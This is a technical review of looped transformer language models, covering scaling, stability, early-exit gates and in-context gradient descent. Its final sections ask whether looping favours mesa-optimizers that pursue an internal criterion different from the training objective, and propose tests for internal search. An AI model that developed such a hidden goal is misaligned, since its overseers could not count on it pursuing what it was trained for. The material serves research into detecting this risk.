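Most comparisons that favour looping hold the number of parameters fixed and let the looped model do extra arithmetic. In *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026), for instance, a looped model with 770 million parameters scored 25.1 on a collection of language tests, almost the same as the 25.5 scored by an untied model with 1.3 billion. The looped model ran the middle third of its layers eight times, so it applied about 3.3 times as many layers as it stored and did roughly twice as much arithmetic as the larger model.

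Prairie and colleagues then ran a fairer test for cases where a model has to stay small, perhaps because it must fit on a phone. They fixed the number of parameters and the total training computation, and varied how they split that computation between more loops and more text. With 140 million parameters and a small budget, training on more text without looping worked best. With a budget 64 times larger, a model with ten loops scored 16.2 on the same tests, compared with 15.0 for one that used the whole budget on text. The best number of loops grew roughly as the budget to the power 0.40, and the best number of tokens as the budget to the power 0.78, so doubling the budget should raise the loops by about a third and the text by about 70 per cent. These results show how to divide extra computation when adding weights is impossible, but not whether adding weights would have been better.

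*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* addresses that question directly. Its models loop a block two, four or eight times or not at all, but always apply 20 layers per token, so models of equal width do about the same arithmetic. From 116 training runs, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis fitted the following law for the loss L, the average error in predicting the next token:

L = E + A · (N_once + r^φ · N_rec)^(−α) + B · D^(−β)

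N_once is the number of parameters used once per token, N_rec is the number in the shared block, r is the number of loops and D is the number of training tokens. E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. φ measures how much the extra loops help. A value of 0 would mean they add nothing, and a value of 1 would mean that looping a block r times is as good as having r different blocks.

The fitted exponent was 0.46, with a 95 per cent range of 0.41 to 0.53. By this fit, two loops are worth about 1.4 different blocks, four loops about 1.9 and eight loops about 2.6. For example, a model with 410 million parameters and four loops predicted text as well as an untied model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an untied model with a billion. At the best model size for each amount of training compute, looped models had higher perplexity than untied ones, by 3 to 6 per cent with two loops,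 5 to 8 per cent with four and 9 to 13 per cent with eight. Two more runs, with about 20 times the most compute used in the main experiment, showed the same gap at four loops, so the gap does not seem to vanish with scale.

The value of φ depends on the design. Hyperconnections, which carry two parallel streams of the hidden state between loops and mix them, raised it to 0.65. At some budgets the two-loop model then matched or beat the untied one, though the untied model had no hyperconnections, which might have helped it too. Backpropagating through only the later half of the loops lowered φ to 0.38. The loss still improved, because skipping the backward passes through the earlier loops saved about 30 per cent of the computation, which was used to train on more text.

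### Equal time instead of equal arithmetic

The best case for looping at a fixed budget comes from Loopie, introduced in *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Loopie is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it stores many alternative feed-forward networks and uses only a few for each token. The larger version has 20 billion parameters, about 2 billion of which are active per token.

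Loopie repeats each layer before moving to the next. It runs three layers looped twice in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, whereas Ouro would run them in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. Gao and colleagues trained a smaller Loopie both ways. Repeating each layer separately did slightly worse at first and better after about 1.2 trillion tokens. This order also suits large training clusters, in which different machines hold different layers, because the data never has to travel back from the last machine to the first.

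The comparison started from an untied model of 48 layers and width 2,048, with 30 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues then took these steps:

1. They halved the stored layers to 24 and ran each twice, which left the arithmetic unchanged.
2. Because training has to keep the activations of only 24 layers, the memory needed for them halved. Each processor could then handle twice as many sequences at a time, which made better use of it.
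3. They spent the time saved on a larger model, and chose 27 layers of width 2,304 because its measured time per training step came closest to that of the untied model.

Loopie trailed the untied model for most of the run, but overtook it on the average of eight tests after roughly 600 billion of the 800 billion tokens and stayed ahead. The looped version also did better in four pairs of smaller models, whose untied versions had 0.15 to 1 billion active parameters.

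Gao and colleagues call this a match in compute, but it is a match in time. By their own formula, Loopie does 1.42 times the arithmetic of the untied model (27 × 2 × 2,304² versus 48 × 2,048²). It takes the same time because it keeps its processors busier. This saves money for anyone who pays for a cluster by the hour, and Gao and colleagues saw similar gains on several kinds of processor. The advantage would probably shrink on hardware with enough memory to run the untied model in larger batches too. It also doesn't carry over to inference, where Loopie stores a third fewer weights but does more arithmetic per token.

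Loopie doesn't contradict an exponent below one. The evidence is fairly consistent that, for the same amount of arithmetic, repeating a layer helps text prediction less than adding a new one, and the knowledge tests show the same pattern. The evidence on reasoning is less settled. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) looped a four-layer block up to 12 times and found that accuracy grew with the logarithm of the effective depth, for looped and untied models alike. On small reasoning exercises, depth from looping counted 1.19 times as much as depth from new layers. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference on such exercises or on mathematical word problems, even in their largest runs, and suggest that training data with more reasoning might reveal one.

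### Why so many designs stop at two

Gao and colleagues also compared looping every layer N times with storing N times as many layers. The benefit of looping was largest at two loops, and each further loop added less while using as much computation as the second. They argue that a third loop is worthwhile only if it helps more than other uses of the same computation, such as widening the model or training on more text, and it didn't.

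In LoopCoder-v2, additional loops made performance worse. LoopCoder-v2 trained four versions of a 7-billion-parameter programming model from scratch, each on 18 trillion tokens, with one to four loops in both training and use. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects, and LiveCodeBench uses competition problems. The last column is the average of ten tests.

| Loops | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | Average |
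|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0 | 27.4 | 38.0 |
| 2 | 64.4 | 35.4 | 46.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 22.4 | 24.5 | 34.3 |

Adding a second loop raised the SWE-bench Verified score by 21 points, but adding a third lowered it by more than that. The two-loop model did about twice as much arithmetic as the one-loop model on the same number of tokens. Written reasoning still helped the two-loop model, since a version trained to write out its working scored 62.3 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 35.4 for the version without that training.

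*LoopCoder-v2* blames the decline partly on a shortcut that makes looping fast. In an ordinary looped model, a token's second loop must wait for its first. Here the input to each later loop is instead

input for token i = embedding of token i + previous loop's state for token i − 1

During generation, the model has already computed everything about token i − 1, so all the loops for token i can run at the same time. However, each loop then works from the state of token i − 1 instead of token i's own. The developers measured this mismatch between neighbouring states and found that it stayed about the same from loop to loop, while the useful change made by each loop shrank. On this account, the harm from the mismatch outweighs the benefit of looping after the second loop.

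The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The mismatch is reported as 30 to 45 times larger than the gain, but this compares a distance between vectors with a change in probabilities, which are in different units. In the four-loop model, the size of the change in the output was 1.75 at the second loop, 1.32 at the third and 1.58 at the fourth, so it did not collapse. Training the same models without the shift between neighbours would be a clearer test, but the study doesn't include one. Ouro has no such shift and improved up to four loops, so two is not a general limit. Huang and colleagues trained language models with five loops, and their recipe also has no fixed two-loop limit.

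### Running past the trained loop count

Ouro shows what happens when a model runs for more loops than it used later in training. Every model in the table trained with eight loops in an early stage and four loops after that. The "Thinking" models received further training on written reasoning. OlympiadBench contains olympiad problems, and AIME 2025 is an American mathematics competition.

| Loops | 1.4B base, MMLU | 1.4B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2.6B Thinking, AIME 2025 |
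|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 2.2 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 59.7 | 68.6 | 40.7 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 70.7 | 75.6 | 50.7 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 71.6 | 76.4 | 50.3 |
| 5 | 66.6 | 72.3 | 71.9 | 49.3 |
| 6 | 65.8 | 69.5 | 69.2 | 46.0 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 66.8 | 39.3 | 24.3 |

The base model loses only three points on MMLU between four loops and eight, while the larger Thinking model loses about half its score on both sets of problems. One likely reason is that the Thinking models write long solutions, so small losses of accuracy at each token add up over thousands of tokens. On a test of harmful requests, however, Zhu and colleagues report that the models' answers kept getting less harmful as the loop count rose past four.

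In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) traced this kind of failure in a much simpler network. They trained a single looped transformer layer to add two four-digit numbers, always with four loops, and then ran it for longer. They tried three kinds of rescaling in four positions within the layer. The kind made almost no difference, but the way the network failed depended on the position. When they rescaled only the input of each step, the step's output was added to the hidden state without rescaling, and the state grew with each loop until accuracy collapsed. When they rescaled after the addition, the state stayed bounded but settled at an unhelpful value, and accuracy fell even sooner. Adding entry and exit layers like Huginn's changed neither pattern. Randomizing the number of training loops helped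 a good deal.

Prairie and colleagues found a related cause of instability during training itself. They rewrote one loop as

h ← A·h + B·e + (everything the transformer layers add)

where h is the hidden state and e is the input from the entry layers. If the last term is ignored, the state can grow without limit whenever A stretches vectors. Huginn's way of combining the state with the input leaves A free to do this. In their tests, the training runs that diverged had learned an A that stretched the state, and those that converged had not.

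Their model, Parcae, makes such stretching impossible. A becomes a list of multipliers, one for each number in the state, and each has the form

exp(−Δ · exp(a))

with a and Δ learned in training. For any positive Δ, the result lies between 0 and 1 whatever value a takes. The designers also rescaled e and drew a separate loop count for each sequence of text. At five learning rates, which set the size of each training step, a design without the constraint trained successfully only at the lowest, and adding extra rescaling made it work at the lowest two. Parcae trained at all five. Prairie and colleagues conclude that the heavy rescaling in Huginn is unnecessary once A is under control, at least in models of this size.

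Stability did not make loops useful indefinitely. Parcae's loss falls along a curve that flattens near the average number of loops used in training:

loss after T loops = floor + Z · exp(−z · T / μ)

Here μ is that training average, and Z and z are fitted constants. Because T is divided by μ, a model trained with eight loops needs four to get as far along its curve as a model trained with four gets in two. Training with more loops lowers the floor but makes the model slower to reach it, which is a drawback for stopping early on easy text. On this evidence, running a language model for more loops than it was trained with brings almost no improvement, even when it does no harm. Extra loops helped the maze networks because a larger maze requires more of the same computation.

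Yang and colleagues took a different approach with Ouro, adding a training penalty when the spectral radius was large. Near a fixed point, the spectral radius is the long-run factor by which a small disturbance grows or shrinks in each loop. If it is below one, the state returns to the fixed point after a small disturbance. Calculating it exactly for a language model would take far too much computation, so they used a quick estimate at each training step. They also varied the number of loops at random. Without the penalty, the smaller Ouro model's score on GSM8K fell 20.5 per cent from its peak after eight loops. With the penalty, it fell 8.3 per cent from a peak that was 4 per cent higher.

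Making a looped model steadier may reduce how much each loop does. Huang and colleagues steadied their language models by limiting the training signal to the last two loops, and the Schwethelm measurements suggest that this limit makes each loop less useful. The two groups used different models, so the trade-off is a guess, but it fits what Yang and colleagues saw in their single layer, where the steadier arrangement was also less capable.

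### What exit gates add

Since most of the benefit comes from the first few loops, a model could save computation by stopping early on easy tokens. Ouro has an exit gate for this, a small unit that outputs the probability of stopping after each loop if the model hasn't already stopped. PonderNet's formula converts these outputs into the overall chance of stopping at each loop. Ouro adds up those chances and stops when the total passes a threshold q, which the user can set, rather than stopping at random. If the gate outputs 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, the totals are 0.10, 0.37 and 0.62, so a threshold of 0.5 stops the model after three loops and a threshold of 0.3 after two.

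Zhu and colleagues found that such a gate tends to collapse in training until it always chooses the last loop. Later loops usually predict slightly better, so training gives them more probability. They then receive more of the training signal, which improves them further and raises their probability again. Popescu and colleagues described the same feedback in the other direction, where early loops take the training that later ones need. Ouro's loss therefore includes a reward for spreading the probability over all four loops, which is mathematically the same as PonderNet's term with an equal prior chance for each loop.

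A second stage then froze the language model and trained only the gate. For every token, it compared the loss after each loop with the loss after the one before, and turned the improvement I into a target probability of continuing:

target = σ(50 · (I − 0.005))

An improvement of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99. An improvement of zero gives 0.44, and so does a loop that made things worse, because the formula counts negative improvement as zero. Training therefore pushes the gate strongly to continue when looping helps but only weakly to stop when it doesn't.

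On MMLU, the gate with this extra training reached about 66 per cent accuracy at an average of 2.5 loops. Always running three loops reached 66.7 per cent, so the gate saved about half a loop on average. The gate without the second stage reached about 64 per cent. An untrained rule that stops when the hidden state changes by less than a set amount came within one or two points of the best gate, at two to three loops on average. The size of that change apparently provides most of the information the gate uses.

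Huginn uses a similar rule, stopping when the predicted probabilities for the next token barely change from one loop to the next. In Geiping and colleagues' tests, this lowered its score on a chat benchmark only slightly, from 5.63 with the full number of loops to 5.56. The number of loops varied by subject, although the model hadn't been trained to do this. Huginn stopped earliest on high-school mathematics and took 3.5 more loops on average on questions about moral scenarios.

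Letting tokens exit after different numbers of loops also complicates later training. Zhu and colleagues tried to improve Ouro by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that turn out correct. The fast software for generating answers is designed for models in which every token takes the same path through the network. They therefore generated answers with all four loops and then treated some tokens as if they had exited early, but this brought no improvement. Training with four loops for every token went smoothly but didn't improve the scores either, perhaps because models this small had little left to gain.

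## Does looping make iterative procedures easier to learn?

In small experiments, looping makes it easier for a network to learn a procedure that repeats one step. Looped networks needed fewer weights, fewer examples or less careful tuning than networks with separate weights for each layer. The effect is weaker in language models and appears mostly on problems whose facts are all in the prompt. Whether looping also favours internal optimization is a separate question, since many repeated procedures never score one option against another.

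### What a network can compute and what training finds

An untied network of the same width and effective depth can compute anything a looped network can. For example, a four-layer block that runs eight times gives the same output for every input as a 32-layer network in which each successive group of four layers is a copy of that block. Conversely, Bai and colleagues proved that one shared layer can reproduce any ordinary stack, provided it is wide enough and receives the input on every pass.

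At equal depth, then, any advantage for looping has to come from training. Sharing weights might give a network an inductive bias towards repeated rules, so that training finds such a rule before it finds a collection of special cases. A looped network might need fewer examples because it has fewer weights. It might also learn a rule that still works when the network runs more loops on a larger problem, as the maze solvers did.

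Proofs about what a loop can express do not settle whether looping makes procedures easier to learn. Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, chose every weight of a looped transformer by hand to make it run programs. The prompt has space for instructions, memory and a scratchpad, and the network carries out one instruction per pass. One version needs only nine layers and a single kind of instruction, which subtracts one stored number from another and jumps to a different line if the result is zero or less. That is enough for the general-purpose computer mentioned earlier, and 13 layers are enough to train a small neural network described in the prompt. A longer program takes more loops but no more layers. Giannou and colleagues caution that their construction has nothing in common with how developers train real language models.

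### One loop as one step of gradient descent

Suppose a prompt gives two examples and a question: when x is 1, y is 3; when x is 2, y is 6; what is y when x is 4? The rule is y = w·x, and the solver has to work out w. Least squares picks the w that minimizes the average squared error over the n examples:

E(w) = (1/2n) Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)²

Gradient descent starts from a guess and repeatedly applies

w ← w + (η/n) Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)·xᵢ

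with a step size η. Start from w = 0 with η = 0.2. The errors are 3 and 6, and the average of error times x is (3 × 1 + 6 × 2)/2 = 7.5, so the first step moves w to 0.2 × 7.5 = 1.5. The errors are now 1.5 and 3, the average is 3.75, and the second step moves w to 2.25. Each step halves the remaining distance to the right answer, 3.

In 2023 von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed how one attention layer can do this, and Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, put the same layer in a loop. The token for each example holds xᵢ and the error rᵢ that the current guess leaves. The token for the question holds its own x, here written x_q, and a running prediction p. One loop computes

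rⱼ ← rⱼ − (1/n) Σ rᵢ·(xᵢ·A·xⱼ)

p ← p + (1/n) Σ rᵢ·(xᵢ·A·x_q)

This is attention without the softmax. The keys and queries are the x values, the match score is xᵢ·A·xⱼ, and the value that moves between tokens is the error rᵢ. The learned weight A does the job of the step size. With A = 0.2, the hidden state reproduces the calculation above:

| | Error at x = 1 | Error at x = 2 | Prediction at x = 4 | Implied w |
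|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| After loop 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 1.5 |
| After loop 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 9 | 2.25 |

The prediction is approaching 12. The network never stores w, so someone searching it for a candidate solution would find only shrinking errors and a growing prediction. A looped network has to learn A once, whereas an untied one has to learn it separately for every layer.

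### What training finds

Each loop multiplies the remaining error by 1 − A·s, where s is the average of x² in the prompt. In the example, s is 2.5, so A = 0.4 would remove the whole error in one loop. But A is a fixed weight, and s varies between prompts. When s is 2, the same A leaves 20 per cent of the error after one loop and 4 per cent after two. When x has several components, s and A become matrices, and the update is preconditioned gradient descent, which takes steps of different sizes in different directions.

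Gatmiry and colleagues proved that the best value of A is close to the inverse of the typical s, and that gradient training gets near it. The proof covers a linear looped transformer with a restricted set of weights, given random prompts with noiseless labels. The training result also assumes that the inputs vary equally in all directions. For ten-component inputs and five loops, the proof requires about 17 trillion examples per prompt, though far fewer were enough in their experiments. Networks trained with only two or five loops kept improving when they ran for longer, including on inputs with a different spread from those in training, as one would expect if they had learned the update itself.

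The guaranteed error in that proof grows with the number of loops, so the proof does not show that more loops help. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) gives a better bound on what the loop can achieve. If κ is the ratio of the examples' widest spread to their narrowest, the error after T loops is at most exp(−T/2κ) times a factor that depends on the size of the question. For κ = 2 and 20 loops, the error is less than 0.01 times that factor. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025) proves that looping improves the final result on this kind of problem.

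Huang, Wang and Lee also studied a one-layer network that writes out its current estimate of w after each step. The best such network takes only a single gradient step without writing out its estimates, but training leads it to take many when it does. A model that writes a chain of thought also applies the same weights repeatedly, so a bias towards repeated procedures may not be unique to looped networks. However, they gave their network the correct estimate at every step during training, while a looped network is usually trained only on the final answer.

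### Why sharing weights can help, and what it costs

The bias is visible in the formula for the remaining error, which is (1 − A·s)² for two loops with the same weight and (1 − A₁·s)(1 − A₂·s) for two untied layers with weights A₁ and A₂. If every training prompt has s equal to 1 or 4, an untied network can set A₁ = 1 and A₂ = 0.25 and make no training errors. The table shows the size of the remaining error for that network, for the looped network with A = 0.4, and for the pair of untied weights with the smallest worst-case error for s between 1 and 4.

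| Network | s = 1 | s = 2.5 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, A = 0.4 twice | 36% | 0% | 36% |
| Untied, fitted to the training prompts | 0% | 56% | 0% |
| Untied, best for the whole range | 22% | 22% | 22% |

The untied network fits the training prompts better than the looped one but does worse on a prompt between them. Adding layers makes this worse, because two layers already fit the training prompts and the rest can take any value. If nine of ten layers are set to 1 and the tenth to 0.25, the training error is still zero, but the final error at s = 2.5 is more than 14 times the starting error. Ten loops with A = 0.4 leave at most 0.6 per cent of the starting error anywhere in the range.

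In a second paper, *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (2024), Gatmiry and colleagues proved a general version. An untied network can reach zero loss on some training distributions while its loss on slightly different prompts grows at least ninefold with each added layer. A looped network avoids this if its training data include enough prompts near the top of the range. Experiments with ten-component inputs were consistent with this, and the gap between the two kinds of network was widest when the training prompts came from only a few scales.

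The last row of the table shows that well-chosen weights that differ between layers do better than tied weights at the same depth. For the gradient-descent kind of attention, the number of untied layers needed grows with √κ, while the number of loops grows with κ. If the data vary a hundredfold (κ = 100), that means about ten layers or about a hundred loops, each multiplied by the same factor. Gatmiry and colleagues note that a looped transformer with more freedom in its weights can run Newton's method instead, which needs only about log κ loops.

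These proofs concern a simplified transformer. In *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained ordinary transformers on prompts that give examples of a hidden function of 20 numbers. The untied network had 12 layers and 9.48 million parameters, while the looped one had a single layer and 0.79 million. Trained with 20 loops, the looped network matched the untied one on linear functions and came close to exact least squares. It did about as well on decision trees and small neural networks, and better on linear functions that depend on only three of the 20 numbers. It also needed fewer distinct training prompts to learn linear functions.

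The looped network used fewer weights but needed more depth. With 12 loops, its single layer did worse than 12 untied layers, and it took about 20 loops to match eight untied layers. It also hadn't learned a general algorithm. It did better than the untied network when the inputs varied more in some directions than others, but worse when Yang, Lee and colleagues tripled every input. Gradient descent with a fixed step would also fail on tripled inputs. In the worked example, tripling x raises s from 2.5 to 22.5, and with A = 0.2 each loop then makes the error 3.5 times larger. The shared failure hints that the trained network was running gradient descent, but doesn't prove it.

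### Following pointers at equal depth

The cleanest comparison at equal depth comes from *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026), which uses a task very similar to the numbered boxes in the first section. Transformers were given a shuffled list of links joining 16 nodes in a single ring and asked which node lies a given number of hops, up to 15, from a starting node. The looped network ran a four-layer block eight times and had 3.2 million parameters, while the untied network had 32 layers and 25.7 million parameters. The table shows how many of five training runs solved the task at each learning rate.

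| Learning rate | Looped, 4 layers × 8 | Untied, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.0003 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

So the untied network can represent a solution and training can find it, but over a narrower range of settings. At the fastest rate, adding a training signal at three intermediate layers let two of five untied runs succeed. With 32 nodes, both kinds of network struggled. One looped run in three reached six hops, and no untied run got past one. Besides sharing weights, the looped networks also received a loop number and started with different initial values for some weights.

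The looped and untied networks solved the task differently. Sesodia and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read each intermediate node from the hidden state. For a four-hop question, the nodes became readable one after another in the looped network, a few layers apart. In the untied network trained at the slower rate, only the starting node was readable for the first 25 layers, and then the whole chain became readable between layers 26 and 30. The looped networks mostly moved one hop per loop when they had enough loops, and several hops per loop when they had only four.

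A bias towards step-by-step methods can also be a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues trained looped networks to track the combined effect of a series of shuffles, and the networks solved a fixed number of positions per loop. Untied transformers learn a parallel method for these tasks, combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then pairs of pairs, which takes five rounds for 32 shuffles. Zhang and colleagues found that sharing weights switched training to the serial method, even when they gave the network the position information that the parallel method requires. Networks trained with only eight loops for 32 shuffles still worked serially. They got 69 per cent of positions right in eight loops and needed 12 loops to reach 95 per cent.

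The same experiments show that a task's theoretical difficulty does not always predict whether a network can learn it. Looped networks fully learned to track the 60 even shuffles of five objects, a task that is hard in principle for a network of fixed depth. Training stalled when they had to track all 120 shuffles, though that task is in the same difficulty class. The obstacle was the size of the table that gives the result of combining any two shuffles, which has 14,400 entries for all 120 shuffles and 3,600 for the even ones. The networks learned the full task once Zhang and colleagues had taught them the table.

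One clear advantage of a serial method is that it can continue for more steps when the network runs more loops. Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) studied tasks that a network can solve by repeating one simple operation as many times as the input's length requires. Zhang and colleagues cite this work as a proof that looped transformers can handle inputs longer than any in training.

### Reasoning more than remembering

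Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues compared looped and untied networks on a wider range of tasks in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a single layer, the same layer looped, and an untied network as deep as the looped one.

| Task | One layer | One layer, looped | Untied, equal depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 three-digit numbers | 0.0 | 99.6 (12 loops) | 100.0 |
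| Hopping back 32 times through a string of letters | 49.0 | 99.5 (6 loops) | 99.6 |
| School arithmetic problems in symbols | 24.5 | 73.2 (8 loops) | 73.2 |

Here looping barely reduced accuracy, but it didn't improve it either. The networks were tested on the same problem sizes they were trained on, so the results show that these tasks need depth more than a large number of weights.

In language models, the pattern depended on the task. Saunshi and colleagues trained models on 250 billion tokens, using an untied 24-layer model with a billion parameters as the reference. Closed-book questions require the model to recall facts, while open-book questions include a passage that contains the answer. In the variable-tracking tests, the model reads a short chain such as a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b and must give the value of d.

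| Model | Perplexity | Closed-book | Open-book | Arithmetic word problems | Variable tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 untied layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, 2 loops | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, 6 loops | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 24 untied layers, pushed to be alike | 7.38 | 12.5 | 36.2 | 36.4 | 57.2 |

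A four-layer block looped six times beat the 24-layer model at variable tracking, but it recalled far fewer facts and predicted text less accurately. On the arithmetic problems, a 12-layer block looped twice also beat the 24-layer model, but the untied 12- and 24-layer models were only 2.6 points apart, so that result may be partly due to chance.

The last row is the most direct evidence of an inductive bias. Saunshi and colleagues kept all 24 layers separate but added a training penalty when the weights of successive four-layer blocks differed in direction. The blocks ended up almost parallel. Perplexity didn't change, but scores rose by seven points on arithmetic and almost ten on variable tracking. Because the layers stayed separate, fewer parameters can't explain the gain. The gain depended on the penalty's strength, and a weaker penalty left variable tracking below the reference.

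Other comparisons are less favourable. *LoopFormer* (Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi, 2026) compared 24 untied layers with three layers looped eight times, in models trained on 25 billion tokens. The plain looped model averaged 42.9 per cent on ten language tests and the untied one 45.3. The paper's own design, in which each loop receives information about how far along it is and how large a step to take, averaged 44.8. Most of those tests measure general knowledge and language understanding. In the compute-matched language models described earlier, looping did not consistently improve results on reasoning exercises.

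Adding loops to existing models does seem to teach them something that separate layers need more parameters to learn. In the experiments of Berghaus and colleagues, looping improved one model's results on longer stories, and training the unlooped version for six times as long or on more data did not close the gap. Giving every pass its own layers came close, but took nearly twice the parameters. However, with K loops, each one moves the hidden state 1/K of the way towards the block's output, so four loops follow roughly the same path as two in smaller steps, rather than carrying out a longer procedure.

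A large looped model can look like a repeated program or like a deep network, depending on what one measures. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) estimates the average effect of a change to the hidden state on later hidden states. The effect of such a change on the next loop's state was practically identical across Huginn's loops and fairly similar across Ouro's. When measured by effects on the final output, however, Ouro behaved like any 192-layer network, in which a layer's contribution depends on its position.

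### Does this favour mesa-optimizers?

Hubinger and colleagues expected weight sharing, time to compute and pressure to compress to favour mesa-optimizers, as the first section described for the first two. A set of stored responses grows with the number of situations it covers, whereas a search procedure and its criterion stay the same size. If training favours compact solutions, it should therefore favour search, and sharing parameters is one way to make solutions compact. A looped network has few weights for its depth because it reuses them, and it can run for many steps, so it seems to meet all three conditions.

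The experiments support part of the argument. Saunshi and colleagues' looped models were relatively weak at recalling stored facts and strong at working things out from the prompt, as one would expect from pressure to compress. Sesodia and colleagues found that sharing weights made a step-by-step solution easier to reach. Depth also mattered, since none of their networks with an effective depth of eight or less solved the task.

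Most of the procedures these networks learned were not optimization, though. Adding numbers, following links, combining shuffles and filling dead ends in a maze all repeat a step, but none of them involves comparing alternatives. Compression favours the shortest procedure that fits the data, and in most of these tasks that procedure is not search.

Least squares is the exception, because the loop that Gatmiry and colleagues analysed improves a solution step by step against a measure of error. It therefore fits the definition of internal optimization reasonably well, even though the solution exists only implicitly. This doesn't require shared weights. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction works in a network whose layers have separate weights, with one gradient step per layer, and they found that a one-layer network learned a single step in training. *Uncovering Mesa-optimization Algorithms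 in Transformers*, a later paper by von Oswald and a different group of colleagues, proposed that ordinary transformers build a loss from the examples in the prompt and then minimize it over several layers. Looping lets such a procedure be stored in less memory and, judging by the regression experiments, makes it more reliable on unfamiliar data.

These optimizers also don't show the danger that worried Hubinger and colleagues, an internal criterion that differs from the training criterion. The network's internal criterion is squared error on the examples, and training also scored it by squared error. When the inputs triple in size, a loop of this kind still has the same objective, but it fails because its steps are too long.

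The number of loops also matters. In Sesodia and colleagues' experiments at the fastest learning rate, a 16-layer block looped twice never solved the task, although it had the same effective depth as the networks that did. Many looped language models also loop a large shared block only twice, so they have much less pressure to compress and much less room for a long search than a one-layer network that loops 20 times.

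### Predicting people who have goals

Language models might have another reason to learn to plan. Hubinger and colleagues observed that people often act as optimizers, so a system that predicts people may have to reason about optimization, and could then use the same machinery to optimize. For example, suppose a model has to predict the next line of a letter from a tenant who wants her deposit back. She has dated photographs and a signed inventory, but her landlord ignores her calls. What she writes next depends partly on what she thinks will work. A model that could weigh her options as she does should predict the line better than one that knows only the usual phrases of a complaint.

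The toy model from the first section gives this argument some support. Letters, negotiations, legal briefs and chess commentary involve an enormous number of situations, so the precomputed share for each is small. A general routine that takes a goal and a situation and finds a promising action would help with all of them. As with any search, a looped network would have to learn this routine only once.

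Several things would weaken the claim. Chess networks that play strongly without tree search suggest that good heuristics may predict planners well enough. People also act from habit, and matching what they do may take much less calculation than finding the best action. Writers often state their plans before carrying them out, so the model can read the plan instead of working it out. Planning may also improve predictions much less than knowing facts and phrasing does. In Saunshi and colleagues' models, looping recovered at most half of the perplexity improvement lost by removing layers, which suggests that predicting text depends heavily on stored knowledge.

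Even a model that learned to plan this way would not necessarily have a goal of its own. The planning routine would take its goal from the writer being predicted, such as the tenant in one letter and the landlord in the reply. A worrying mesa-optimizer would pursue the same goal across many contexts, including when it acts on its own behalf, and predicting many different writers gives a model no obvious reason to settle on a single goal.

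The claim that human text rewards planning inside the loop can be tested. Saunshi and colleagues compared looped and untied models at the same overall perplexity and found that the looped ones were better at answering questions about a passage but no better at recalling facts. The same method could compare the models on passages where the next line depends on someone's plan and on passages of similar difficulty where it does not. If looped models had no extra advantage on the passages that depend on a plan, the claim would be hard to defend.

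## Do looped networks really search or optimize inside?

At least one looped network, which plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, searches in a limited sense. Researchers have read its plans from its hidden state, changed them, and traced the weights that build them. The evidence for looped language models is much weaker. In most of those that researchers have examined closely, the first loop determines most of the output tokens, and later loops mainly make the model more confident in them.

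### A test with four questions

Internal optimization requires options, a criterion, and a choice that depends on the criterion. An experimenter can check for it with four questions:

1. Does the hidden state represent several options, such as two routes for the same box?
2. Does it also represent how good each option is?
3. If the experimenter changes that score, does the network's choice change too?
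4. Does the choice improve when the network runs for longer?

The third question helps avoid the easy mistake of assuming that a network uses every quantity that can be read from its hidden state. Researchers often read such quantities by training a simple classifier, called a probe. If a probe can read the length of each route, but raising the length of one route never changes the network's choice, then the network isn't choosing by length.

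The test for search is also stricter than the test for planning. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and reserves "search" for generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. A chess player who has memorized the first ten moves of an opening has a plan but hasn't searched for it.

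Dead-end filling fails the test because it never compares routes. The looped least-squares network comes closer to passing, because it uses the errors in its one candidate answer to improve that answer.

### Why settling does not pass

Yang and colleagues treat a stable fixed point as the completion of a language model's reasoning, and a state that closes in on an answer does look like an optimizer approaching its optimum. The one-number network z ← 0.5z + 3, which settles at 6, shows why the resemblance can mislead. Each of its loops is exactly one step of gradient descent on (z − 6)²/2 with a step size of 0.5, because

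z − 0.5 · (z − 6) = 0.5z + 3

But the network only halves a number and adds three. It doesn't represent alternatives or an error, and the function it supposedly minimizes exists only in our description of the network.

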